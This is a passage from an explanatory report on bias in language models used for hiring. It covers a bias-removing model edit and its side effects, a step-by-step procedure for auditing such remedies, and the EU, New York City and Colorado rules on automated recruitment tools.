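The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the CVs that mentioned universities. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using short invented scenarios, not these CVs, so the edit's success on the CVs is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one wording. They cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but transferred poorly to other prompts.

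The table shows the side effects as percentages. The first two columns are scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the last two are the share of applicants accepted with the realistic prompts.

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
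| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. But moving every CV to the midpoint should raise one group's rate about as much as it lowers the other's, so the rise suggests that the edit also made this model more lenient.

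An employer can't edit a commercial model that it can use only through the developer's service. The experiment also covered only IT jobs, two racial groups and two sexes. Men dominate IT, yet the models favoured women, which is the opposite of the bias that a stereotyped picture of the job would produce. The edit therefore still needs testing in occupations where that bias appears. Karvonen and Marks did not try to remove stereotypes about jobs, so the model may still associate nurses with caregiving. The edit also would not correct a job's prestige rating.

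### A checking procedure

Developers tend to test a remedy on the cases they had in mind when they designed it. An independent check could follow these steps, before and after the remedy:

1. Fix the list of occupations in advance, with ordinary jobs from every major group. Retesting only the worst-rated jobs exaggerates the improvement, because some of their errors were partly chance.
2. Choose a human benchmark for each question and record its date.
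3. Ask each question in several ways, including some the developer hasn't seen. For hiring, add realistic details such as the employer's name and how selective it is.
4. Test every version of the model in use, with the settings its users will have, and repeat the test after each update.
5. Report the result for each occupation as well as the average.
6. Include an indirect test, such as pairing words or inventing CVs.
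7. Include a test on decisions, such as matched CVs, and allow the model to call a tie.

The fifth step matters because a remedy can reduce the average gap while widening the gap in some occupations. In the earlier example of a model with both biases, a general preference for women partly offset job-picture bias, so women were only two points behind men in the job that was 10 per cent women. If a remedy removes only the general preference, the average gap falls to zero, but women's disadvantage in this job doubles to four points.

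Allowing ties matters because forced choices can make models look biased when they aren't. In 41,717 comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that a standard forced-choice test produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, as if models chose one group 39 times for every 100 times they chose the other. The format and the order of the options caused this gap. The study also found that all the models recognised obvious cues to an applicant's group perfectly and differed only on faint ones, so an auditor should include both kinds.

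The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and test enough CVs to detect it. For matched pairs,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(share of pairs in which the decision changes / number of pairs)

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, race changed one model's decision in about 6 per cent of pairs. Measuring a rate of that size to within one percentage point requires about 2,300 pairs for each occupation.

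### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so it must meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and assessment of risks to people's rights. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, with separate rules for public authorities. The amendment also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but doesn't require anyone to do so.

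The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the duties will cover tools such as software that ranks CVs, scores applicants' answers or targets job adverts at particular people. Having a recruiter review the results doesn't by itself exempt a tool. The guidelines also point out that EU equality law already applies to access to employment, so the delay doesn't make discrimination by software legal.

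New York City already requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias and to notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state's comptroller called it "ineffective". In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the city to be stricter under a new commissioner and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. An audit that combined all occupations could still miss biases that cancel out across them.

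Colorado has weakened its rules. A law passed in 2024 would have required developers and employers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops that duty. It requires employers to explain an automated decision that goes against someone and, as Mondaq notes, to offer human review on request. LawFuel reports that a court has paused enforcement until after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

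Applicants can also sue. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) says that courts are letting claims against software suppliers proceed, as in the Workday case, but that employers remain responsible for the outcome.

These hiring rules cover how candidates are treated, and generally not what a chatbot tells someone about an occupation. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves and tools that suggest courses to students. But a system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk if an employment agency's caseworkers use it. A separate EU duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Forkast, but it doesn't govern the chatbot's advice.

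The draft guidelines come closest to regulating how a model describes a job when they discuss job adverts. They exempt software from the high-risk duties if it turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into an advert, but not if it determines the required qualifications itself, because those requirements can affect who gets hired.
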